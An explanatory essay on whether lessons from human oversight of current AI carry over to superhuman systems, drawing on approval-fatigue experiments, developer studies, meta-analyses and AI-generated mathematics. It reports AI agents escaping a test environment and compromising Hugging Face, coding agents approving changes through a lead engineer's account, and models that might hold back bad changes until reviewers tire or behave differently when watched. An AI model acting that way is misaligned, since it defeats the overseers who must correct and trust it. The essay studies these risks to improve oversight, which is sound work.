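# Does experience of overseeing current AI transfer to superhuman systems?

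## What is oversight experience, and what would it mean for it to transfer?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means people monitoring, checking, correcting or stopping an AI system before, during or after its use. Programmers do this when they approve a coding assistant's steps, and radiologists do it when they check an automated reading of a scan. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Over some years of this work, people and institutions have built up a track record of supervised cases and the failures found in them, along with lessons about what works.

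Most oversight experience comes from systems whose work a competent supervisor could understand and correct, given time. AI companies are now trying to build superhuman systems, which would outperform the best human experts. A system that does so in only one field is narrowly superhuman. Nobody can practise supervising such systems before they exist, so people planning to do it have to reason from existing ones. People disagree about how far that reasoning can be trusted.

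### What overseers do now

The most common kind of oversight is probably approving the actions of an agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked its user for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. To test how carefully people checked them, the company paid 1,053 professional testers to work through coding sessions, and in each session it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to justify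 replacing human approval with that check, and the testers had less to lose than a programmer at work because the code was not their own. Low stakes do not explain the decline within sessions as easily, though, because the stakes stayed the same throughout.

Reviewing finished work is a different activity from approving an agent's actions. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they check a coding agent's output. One read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on them to explain the code in meetings. Others took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Every correction meant checking again, since the agent might have changed something elsewhere while fixing the fault. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers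 and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. A command that deletes data or reads a password file may leave no trace in the code that the reviewer later reads.

Monitoring an AI system in use extends over weeks and many cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that uses an AI tool to find bleeding in head CT scans. A senior radiologist audits individual diagnoses, while a clinical safety officer watches the aggregate results for drift, a gradual change in the tool's performance that no single scan would reveal.

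Before a release, auditors try to make a system fail. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack the automated check just described before Anthropic made it the default. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and reported the ones the check missed to Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the check, Apollo tested it again, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The share of attacks that the check missed fell from 12% to 7%. Auditors of a complete model must assess more broadly what it can do and tends to do, but they too must use tests they chose to infer what will happen in situations they will not see.

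Investigation comes after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from their test environment and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Deviant Machines* (2026) applies research on industrial accidents to the published accounts of this and similar incidents. People were partly at fault. OpenAI had warning signs in late May, but nobody escalated them, and evaluations resumed after a partial fix. OpenAI now requires its responders to pause any activity they cannot clear within 30 minutes.

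### Two notions of oversight

The literature on human oversight grew out of law, psychology and the study of how people work with machines. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, defines its subject as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and is able to intervene. Gaube and colleagues add a measure of success, namely that harm becomes less likely or less severe. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, take over from earlier work four conditions on which effective oversight depends:

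- epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the system and about the consequences of stepping in;
- causal power: the overseer can actually change what happens;
- self-control: the overseer is master of his or her own actions, and not exhausted or under threat;
- fitting intentions: the overseer wants to do the job properly.

Real oversight arrangements often lack one of them. When the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to set school grades in 2020, it had an external advisory group, but as the EDPS notes, the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

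Scalable oversight is a research programme within machine learning whose name has changed meaning. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes a 2016 definition, in which the problem is to train a model with only limited human supervision, and a 2022 definition, in which it is to supervise systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Methods for the later problem usually give the human supervisors help from other AI systems. In one method, a model argues against a second copy of itself while a person judges, in the hope that checking an argument is easier than producing one. Another, from *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025), combines partial judgements from people, none of whom could assess the whole task.

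The distinction matters because almost all the experience is with human oversight. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a leading AI company uses a scalable oversight protocol in production. They also know of no literature on the reverse problem of extending human supervision to the volume of work that AI systems now produce. Methods designed for superhuman systems therefore have hardly any operating history, and long experience is available only for methods used on weaker systems.

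Two further terms describe what might change. The capability gap is how much better a system is at a task than the person or team that supervises it. Strategic behaviour is acting differently depending on whether the system expects to be watched, caught or stopped. These vary independently, since a weak system might try to deceive its supervisors and do it badly, and a superhuman one might be candid. For this reason, the researcher Ansh proposes in a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, that every oversight method be tested twice, once for models that are not scheming (trying to defeat their supervisors) and once for models that are. In the first test, experimenters hold back the right answers in some field and see how close the supervisors get to them. In the second, a hostile team builds models that try to make the method fail, and the method should still work.

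### Three kinds of lesson

Some lessons from overseeing today's AI are about the AI itself, such as "its reasoning text reveals bad intent." Many models write out a chain of thought, the reasoning text a model produces while it works on a task. A monitor who has often seen misconduct planned openly in that text may conclude that reading it is a good safeguard, but that finding is about certain models trained in certain ways. Even now the text is an imperfect guide. In interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, one developer estimated that the agent's account of its own actions was wrong about a tenth of the time, and said it was no less confident when wrong.

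Other lessons concern the human supervisor. The best known is that people stop reading what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes to approval fatigue. This group also includes lessons about automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows that it is wrong) and deskilling (losing a skill by letting a machine do the work).

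Other lessons are about the organisation, such as "safety staff are overruled near a launch". These are often older than modern AI. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) begins with the space shuttle *Challenger*. On the evening before the launch in January 1986, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol argued that freezing weather could make the rocket seals fail. They were overruled, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts. Earlier flights had returned safely with eroded seals, and each had made the next launch easier to approve. Sociologists call this process normalization of deviance.

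### Transfer as a claim about conditions

A lesson transfers when it remains true of a kind of system that nobody has tested it on. It carries over if whatever made it true is still present. To predict whether a lesson will transfer, one has to work out why it held and whether that reason still applies to the new system.

Anthropic's experiment with the testers shows that the explanation for an oversight failure may transfer to superhuman agents even if the remedy doesn't. The testers plausibly missed dangerous commands because they received many requests and almost all were harmless. That doesn't depend on how capable the agent is, so people may well stop reading a superhuman agent's requests too. The obvious remedy, reading more carefully, is less likely to transfer because it works only if a careful reader can recognise a dangerous command. The commands in the experiment were clearly dangerous,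 but a superhuman agent could take a harmful step that even the most alert reader wouldn't recognise.

The four conditions of Ditz and colleagues help show where oversight can fail. A growing capability gap reduces epistemic access, because the overseer understands less of what the system does. Strategic behaviour by the system also threatens epistemic access, and it threatens causal power if the system works to avoid being stopped. Fatigue and poor motivation weaken the overseer's self-control and intentions, however capable the system is.

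### The two positions

The case against transfer is that current oversight depends on conditions that a superhuman system would remove. Ansh points out that ordinary machine learning relies heavily on human labellers who are more capable than the model they are training, and that this arrangement works less well as models improve. A system that behaves strategically could also do well wherever people can check it and cause harm where they cannot. On this view, today's record is weak evidence of how oversight would work on a superhuman system, and it may do damage by giving people confidence in methods that are about to stop working.

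Those who expect transfer reply that the failures on record have mostly come from inattention, workload and pressure to deliver, rather than a lack of understanding, and that a better model leaves these causes in place. The testers could have recognised the dangerous commands, and OpenAI had warning signs seven weeks before the outage. Barkett and colleagues hold that AI companies face the pressures that preceded earlier disasters "regardless of how capable AI systems become", although they concede that the evidence so far is also consistent with organisations that are learning. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before any of it is beyond an expert's understanding.

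The two sides are mostly discussing different lessons, and each could be right about its own. They disagree about what to fix. If oversight fails because people can no longer understand the system's work, even a rested, well-led and fully attentive team will fail, and the lessons about people will be true but of little use. But oversight could fail earlier, because overseers stop paying enough attention to work that experts could still have followed. Better methods for judging superhuman output would then arrive too late to help.

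### A running example

A software team of three people and one coding agent illustrates the dispute. One person writes the agent a brief, and the agent edits the code, asking permission before it runs commands. It then submits a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes for others to inspect. After automated tests run, one of the other two people must approve the changes before they enter the product.

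The team is invented but resembles a real one. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes three engineers at Bashi AI, a London financial technology company, who worked under a similar rule. From 3 October 2026, all 263 changes merged into the product's main version, excluding those by automated update tools, had the required approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them, a coding agent had submitted the only approval through the technical lead's account. Manji, who was the technical lead, had made some of those decisions himself and left others to the agents, and he kept no record of which were which.

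Suppose first that the invented team has a weak agent. It misreads a requirement, forgets an unusual case, or refers to code that does not exist. Any member can find such faults with an hour of patient checking. Now suppose an agent that programs better than anyone on the team replaces it, while the people, the rule, the tests and the deadlines stay the same. Most of its changes are improvements, and some use designs none of the three would have thought of. Reviewers who cannot follow a change can no longer tell whether it contains a subtle flaw or a good idea too advanced for them to understand. The tests still pass, but the team wrote them to catch the faults it could imagine, so they may miss others.

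The members may stop reading well before that point. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying he barely looks at raw code any more. He describes a growing dependence on the models and a loss of both the ability and the will to take ownership of their work, so the two causes are already hard to distinguish in his account.

In the example, whether an agent behaves strategically is separate from how capable it is. Either agent might work the same way whether or not anyone is looking, or might hold its worst changes until Friday afternoon, when the reviewers are tired. A reviewer who rereads a Friday change on Monday can still find the fault if the weak agent wrote it, but a second reading may be no better than the first if the strong agent did.

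## Why do two research communities read the same record differently?

The two positions correspond roughly to two groups of researchers who publish mostly in different places. Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines), human-computer interaction, law and AI ethics study people who supervise deployed systems. The other group works on AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, and many of its members worry most about systems that do not exist yet. Both groups would accept the result of Anthropic's experiment with the testers, but they would draw different lessons from it.

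### What each community counts as a failure

Researchers on human oversight collect data mainly about people. A typical experiment asks participants to check a system's outputs and records how many errors they find. Dhanorkar and colleagues complain that the field consists largely of these artificial tasks and conceptual writing without data, and that neither provides much information about what overseers do at work. Researchers in the field also build on decades of research on automation in aviation, nuclear power and factories.

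Gaube and colleagues say oversight fails when an overseer misses a wrong output, cannot intervene effectively, or introduces errors or biases that the system did not have. They consider it most serious when an organisation makes someone responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means, because everyone else then believes that a person is in control. At the lowest of their three levels of success, a person takes over when the system reaches its limits. At the next, the person finds and overrides its errors, and at the highest, person and system together do better than either would alone. All of this assumes an overseer who can do the task, or can at least recognise when it has gone wrong. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), domain experts usually take the role for that reason.

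Alignment researchers collect data mainly about models. They cannot experiment on a superhuman system, so they use current models as stand-ins. Researchers working on AI control, for instance, assume that a model is trying to defeat its safeguards and ask whether the safeguards would hold. Alignment researchers count it as a failure if a harmful action gets through or a model has learned the wrong goal. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Researchers have outlined one for deploying a powerful model that might be misaligned, but Bodkin and colleagues report that nobody has yet demonstrated such a case.

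*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes two complaints that keep the wider fields of AI safety and AI ethics apart. Ethics researchers say that concern about speculative catastrophes draws money and attention away from harms that people already suffer. Researchers on the engineering side reply that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague to build into a system. On oversight, alignment researchers object that the evidence comes from systems people can still understand. Some add that tests run before a system is able to seize control don't show how it will act once it can.

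People who study overseers have a less familiar answer, based on how alignment training works. Many companies train models on human ratings of the models' answers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that if the raters' judgement has deteriorated through reliance on AI, this training will reward systems for keeping it poor. It proposes auditing the ratings against independent measures of how well people are overseeing the system. If this is right, alignment researchers cannot leave the problem of human attention to others, because one of their main methods depends on it. The argument weakens somewhat as developers replace human ratings with model ratings, although that also removes a way for people to correct the system.

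### How the division arose

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, traces the split between the two communities to the early decades of AI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted machines that would design better machines and far exceed human intelligence. The first of them would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Supervision was a concern from the start, though Good expected the machine to provide the method for controlling it.

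When predictions of human-level AI failed, most researchers turned to systems for particular tasks. Baum dates the opposing faction to this period. Talk of human-level machines came to seem unscientific, and researchers feared it would damage their reputations. The quarrel grew sharper after 2014, when advances in deep learning made ambitious forecasts more plausible and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which warned that superintelligent machines could destroy humanity. Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, replied in the *New York Times* in 2016 that this worry distracted from discrimination by systems already in use. Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

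Baum calls the two sides "presentists" and "futurists", and observes that they reason in opposite directions. Presentists start with existing AI and ask what it does to society. Many futurists start with an impact that would change the whole course of civilisation and ask what AI could cause it. A presentist will therefore find a hospital's record of missed bleeds important in itself, while a futurist will want to know whether it bears on the systems that could cause a catastrophe, and may put it aside if it doesn't.

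### Proposals to join them

Baum wanted to replace this division with one between people who develop AI for the benefit of society and people who develop it for its intellectual interest. Presentists and futurists in the first group could then work together on professional norms, technical research and policy. His case depends on transfer. He expects norms about social responsibility to last until systems that are now far off are built, and he expects the officials and lawyers who deal with present AI to gain skills they will need later. He compares these norms to the lasting norms against slavery and racism. The comparison is a reason for hope, but it is little evidence about whether any particular method of supervision will still work.

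His technical example was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), the research agenda that gave scalable oversight its older definition. Its lead author, Dario Amodei, told an interviewer that its problems mattered for both near-term and long-term AI, and that people from both factions had praised it. So the two communities shared the topic of scalable oversight at first, and it became specific to one of them only after its meaning changed.

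Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, call the perceived disconnect between the two sets of concerns a mistake. They argue that research directions, policies and collaborations developed now could significantly affect long-term outcomes, and that people working on immediate problems could use the forecasting done by those working on long-term ones. This claim is weaker than the claim that oversight experience transfers to superhuman systems, and easier to defend. For example, a rule that people must approve an agent's actions could shape practice for decades even if it stopped protecting anyone after five years.

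Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, doubted that there were two camps to reconcile. They found that writers used "near-term" and "long-term" inconsistently, sometimes within a single definition, and proposed four separate dimensions instead:

- capabilities: whether research concerns current systems or much more advanced ones;
- impacts: whether it concerns immediate effects or effects far in the future;
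- certainty: whether the problem is well understood or speculative;
- extremity: whether the researcher gives priority to very large harms.

Each dimension is a matter of degree, and a person's position on one doesn't determine their position on the others. Someone might study today's coding agents because the habits they create could last for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed most of their own work near this combination, which they thought others had neglected. The question of transfer is mainly about the first dimension, capability, because it concerns what we can learn about one level of capability from evidence about another. Certainty and extremity help explain why people care about the answer.

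The two-camp picture also produces pointless arguments. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom by citing a survey of experts who did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not require it to come soon. The two sides actually disagreed about whether work on the problem was important and feasible now, which a larger survey about dates could not have settled.

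Later proposals were less demanding. In *Bridging the gap*, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas borrow the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy for different reasons. An organisation could, for example, require a tested way to stop an agent, whether its managers feared a software bug or a rebellion. But the hostility returned in 2023, when one open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models and a separate statement named extinction as a risk. Prominent ethics researchers, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, attacked both, as Sætra and Danaher (2023) recount in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*. Sætra and Danaher recommend assessing a particular risk separately from the politics of risk.

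### What belongs to "AI safety"

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) dispute the idea that safety research is mainly about existential risk. They searched two academic databases for work on AI or machine learning that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers and added 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. After reading titles and abstracts, and then full texts, they kept 383.

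Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data, and the second largest with a lack of monitoring. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, which includes the classic alignment question of whether an agent would let people correct it. They conclude that AI safety is a continuation of ordinary engineering safety, and that the field should welcome people with no interest in existential risk.

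The review shows that a large body of practical work exists, but it is weaker evidence about the proportions. The search word "robust" was bound to bring in papers on noisy data, and the review acknowledges leaving out the online forums where alignment researchers publish much of their work. It also excluded papers whose findings applied only to a very particular domain, which probably removed many studies of supervision in hospitals or cockpits. The most cited papers under "monitoring" were about explaining what goes on inside a model, whereas a hospital's safety officer monitors results. The search ended on 1 November 2023, so the review contains nothing from the years in which coding agents spread.

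### How separate the literatures are

Two later studies measure how separate the AI safety and AI ethics communities are. In one, Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from the 102,329 at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the co-authorship links, 83.1% joined authors from the same community. Chains of at most five links connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the researchers assigned the labels at random.

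The separation is real but smaller than the headline number suggests. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had a mixed record. The study also presents contact between the fields as depending on very few people, because the best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between them. With random labels the figure was still 86.4%, so nearly all of that concentration comes from the shape of the network, not from any quarrel between the fields.

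*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined what AI ethics and AI safety papers say about each other's field. It covered 1,775 ethics papers from two conferences and 1,780 safety papers, many from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper on how far it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. The model put 95.4% of the papers in a category called "disengagement". Of the ethics papers, 75% never referred to safety, and 60% of the safety papers never referred to ethics. Only 1.48% of ethics papers and 0.34% of safety papers openly attacked the other field. Some ethics papers argued that fears of losing control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack.

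Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define "disengagement" as a refusal, but a paper on mislabelled images could be put in that category simply because it had no reason to discuss ethics. So could a paper that cited the other field in passing. The scoring is also uncertain. When the two researchers scored 272 papers themselves, agreement was modest (0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and revised their scores where they found them convincing.

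Neither study compares research on human oversight with research on scalable oversight, and no such count seems to exist. Neither includes a major conference on human-computer interaction. The people who study deployed systems may be as divided among themselves. *A Systematic Literature Review on Equity and Technology in HCI and Fairness* (2025) found 538 authors in human-computer interaction and 311 at conferences on algorithmic fairness, but only six who had published in both. If there can be so little overlap between people working on the same subject, different views about the future of AI may explain only part of the gap between safety and ethics. Separate conferences and training could account for much of the rest.

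### Evidence, or which systems matter

The two communities appear to disagree about oversight mostly because they differ over which systems matter. Their researchers can agree on every number in Anthropic's experiment and on how the company ran it, and still focus on different problems. A human factors researcher is likely to see a tool that interrupts people too often, and will want to change when and how it does so. An alignment researcher will want to know about commands that no reader could recognise.

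The two communities' standards of evidence are also closer than their quarrel suggests. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh analysed the 163 papers that did not ignore the other field. About three quarters of the papers from each side discussed the need for better evidence for safety claims. Ethics papers argued that many benchmarks lack a clear definition of what they measure. A safety paper warned that a probe meant to detect whether a model believes a sentence may only be detecting the word "not". These papers are an unusual minority, and a language model classified them, but the analysis gives no sign that only one side cares about evidence.

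Some of the dispute is nevertheless factual, and a choice of priorities cannot settle it. Either side could be wrong about whether people's attention fails in the same way when a system is much more capable, whether current systems already work against their supervisors, and whether lessons from weak systems hold for strong ones. Since 2016, the two communities have increasingly had the same cases to explain. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, matters to alignment researchers because the agents got around their limits, and to accident investigators because staff had not escalated a warning.

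Several people already work across the two communities. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, has looked to organisations that run hazardous operations with very few accidents, and *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, treats advanced AI as continuous with earlier technologies. Bodkin and colleagues combine control techniques designed for models that may be hostile with checks on whether people still understand automated research. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI holds a conference for both fields, but Roytburg and Miller, who presented their study there, note that its call for papers still tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

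The broadest framework on the human side, by Gaube and colleagues, came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. The group included computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. They accept that agents acting over many steps create risks that older research on automation did not cover, and that some oversight may be beyond what people can do. But their definition still requires an overseer who understands enough to recognise when to step in. They list what to do when effective oversight is impossible as an open question for the field.

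## What happens to supervision when the system is better at the task than its supervisor?

The first argument against transfer is that as systems become better than their supervisors at a task, the supervisors lose the ability to recognise when to step in, and their own records will not show this loss. A reviewer can log only the errors she recognises. When a system's mistakes become too subtle for her to notice, her log looks the same as it would if the system had stopped making them.

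### How a record can improve while oversight gets worse

Suppose one reviewer in the invented software team checks 1,000 changes by system A, the weak agent, and later 1,000 by system B, the stronger agent that replaced it. System A makes an error in 10% of its changes, and she catches 90% of those errors. System B makes an error in 4% of its changes, but its errors are subtler and she catches 25% of them.

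| Per 1,000 changes | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with an error | 100 | 40 |
| Errors the reviewer finds | 90 | 10 |
| Errors the reviewer misses | 10 | 30 |

The team sees only the errors the reviewer finds. These fall from 90 with system A to 10 with system B, so the record looks nine times better, but the errors that reach the product triple from 10 to 30. System B is the better programmer, since without review it would let 40 errors through, compared with 100 for system A. But the team and its reviewer produced safer software with system A, and a manager could not discover this from the log.

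Let *e* be the share of changes with an error and *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches. The log records *e* × *c*, but the harm depends on *e* × (1 − *c*), which can't be calculated from the log alone. A log with errors in 1% of changes fits system B, but it also fits a system that errs 1% of the time under a perfect reviewer, or one that errs 10% of the time under a reviewer who catches one error in ten. Missed errors increase whenever the share the reviewer misses grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. Here the share she misses grows 7.5 times, from 10% to 75%, while the error rate shrinks 2.5 times, so her misses triple. At system B's error rate, she would miss more errors than before even if her catch rate fell only from 90% to just below 75%.

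The arithmetic shows only that this could happen. It depends on two premises. The first, that the errors a better system still makes are harder to recognise, is plausible because developers correct the errors that they and their testers notice. The second, that recognition declines faster than the error rate, could be true of some tasks and false of others. If system B erred in 0.4% of changes, even a reviewer who caught nothing would let through only four errors per thousand changes, fewer than she missed with system A. Someone who expects experience to transfer could therefore accept all the points about the log and still reply that a good enough system does less harm. This reply assumes that the two systems' errors are about equally serious, which is doubtful if people give the better system more important work.

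A team can try to measure the catch rate by planting errors, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. But people can only plant errors they know to be errors, so planted errors will mostly be the kind people can recognise. The team can also wait for faults to appear in use and count how many had passed review. This gives a fairer sample, provided the faults appear before they do irreversible harm and can be traced to a particular change.

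### Experiments in which people could overrule a better system

Researchers have often tested people who receive advice from a system that outperforms them, although mostly on small tasks with known answers. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. They began with 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. Because the experiments measured different things, they used Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

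On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the people or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is also how many organisations arrange human oversight.

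Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the reversal with one team's experiments, which used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI systems for different tasks. In identifying fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people who saw the AI's answer 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people who saw its answer 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A test on birds alone would have suggested that giving a human the last word improves on the AI's accuracy, but for hotel reviews it lowered accuracy.

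Reviewers can also reject good work, which the example of systems A and B ignored. In the hotel experiment, people corrected some of the AI's mistakes but changed even more of its correct answers to wrong ones, so they were four percentage points less accurate than the AI alone. The experimenters could have raised accuracy by telling participants to accept every answer, but then the participants would no longer have been overseeing the AI.

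One popular remedy was to have the system explain its answer or state how confident it was, but neither made a significant difference in the meta-analysis. Dividing the work in advance, so that the AI did only the parts it did better, looked more promising (*g* = 0.22), but only three experiments had tried it and the result could easily be chance. Tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image, also had a small positive average effect that was not significantly different from zero.

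These results predate the widespread use of coding agents, and most of them concern choices from a short list of options. The effects varied widely between experiments, and the analysis explains only part of the variation. The experiments also measure average performance, whereas overseers of a powerful system may be there to stop a rare disaster. A hospital might accept slightly lower average accuracy if its doctors reliably prevented the few errors that kill. The experiments do not show whether people can do that when the system is generally better than they are. However, they show that adding a person to a better system is not automatically a safeguard, and that the benefit seen with weaker systems can turn into a loss even when the interface stays the same.

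### The reply that checking can be easier than doing

Participants had to judge each hotel review themselves to decide whether the AI was right about it, so people who were worse at judging reviews were also worse at checking the AI. Many other tasks are easier to check than to do. Finding two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check the answer 83 × 97 with a single multiplication. If supervising a superhuman system were like this, its supervisors would not have to match its ability.

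Ansh sorts tasks into those people can do, those they can't do but can evaluate, and those they can neither do nor evaluate. The reply applies to the second group. Ansh doubts that tasks nobody can evaluate are always the hardest. Designing secure cryptographic protocols may be as difficult as AI safety research, and people may be better at judging the protocols only because they have worked on cryptography for longer. Ansh therefore proposes training and testing systems in difficult fields where people can check the results, and hoping that what the systems learn carries over to similar fields where people cannot. This also relies on transfer, but between subjects rather than from one level of ability to a higher one. Ansh expects transfer between subjects to be easier but thinks people will eventually need both kinds. The proposal also assumes that the system does not behave differently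 in the fields people can check.

How easy it is to check work also depends on what the supervisor wants to know. She can confirm that a program crashes on a particular input by running it once, but to confirm that no input makes it crash, she has to test them all or find a general argument. Overseers often need the second kind of assurance. Someone approving a change to a payment system wants to know that the change contains no serious flaw, and an AI system that is better than she is at finding flaws may find some that she would never think to look for.

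A more everyday version of the reply is that organisations already supervise people who know more than their managers. A hospital director cannot judge a surgeon's technique, and a chief executive may not understand the company's software. In *Supervising unreliable experts*, yondonfu says organisations cope through reporting lines, peer review, exercises in which one team attacks another's plans, and reviews of past projects. Supervisors also learn from these methods. A manager who listens to one engineer question another learns which questions are worth asking, and over time knows enough to notice when something is wrong.

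Experience with supervising human experts suggests that a supervisor does not need to be the best expert, but most of the methods rely on the judgement of other experts. A surgeon's colleagues can assess the surgeon because they are surgeons too. If an AI system outperforms every human expert, the only peers available to review it are other AI systems, and people then have to decide whether to trust those reviewers. This experience is therefore better evidence about systems with a narrow lead, whose work the best human experts can still follow, than about systems beyond all of them.

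### What mathematicians could and could not check

In October 2026 OpenAI provided a test of the reply when it published 722 mathematics manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation in which an unreleased model attempted about 4,000 problems. Many of the manuscripts contain claimed solutions to questions that specialists had left open, so the mathematicians who read them were supervising work they had not been able to produce themselves.

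Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a proof written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. The argument may be very long and may use ideas that no mathematician has seen before, but the checking program only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules, which requires no insight into why the proof works. A much stronger model could write much harder proofs and the same program could check them just as well, which makes this one of the best examples of a check that still works when the system is more capable than its supervisor.

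People had to check the remaining results by reading the manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the results that lacked a Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

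Accounts differ about who found the sign error. Infobae credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it had discovered the problems in an internal audit. If outsiders found it, human readers can still catch at least some of this model's mistakes quickly. Either way, the three withdrawals out of 722 count only the errors that somebody has recognised so far, as with system B, so they don't give an error rate.

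Readers could not follow some manuscripts well enough to judge whether they were correct. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, described a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on a problem he had long found interesting, and found it so hard to follow that he would have rejected it if a journal had sent it to him. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* reports that Lee also asked for help from GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, whose response described one of the most prominent results as a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. The result could still be correct. A weaker model might reject a proof because it has found a real mistake or because the proof is too hard for it, and a person who cannot follow the proof either has no easy way to tell which.

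Mathematicians had a similar difficulty earlier in the year with First Proof, a set of ten research problems meant to test whether AI systems could produce proofs that people can check. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt estimates that the models together solved perhaps eight of the ten, while also producing thousands of pages of garbage. They sometimes cited a published theorem as if it were stronger than it was, or made a crucial mistake in the middle of a tedious calculation, where a reader used to students' errors may not look. Litt's description supports the premise that a better system's errors can be harder to find, although it is based on one mathematician's experience, not a measured catch rate.

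### What a formal proof leaves for people to check

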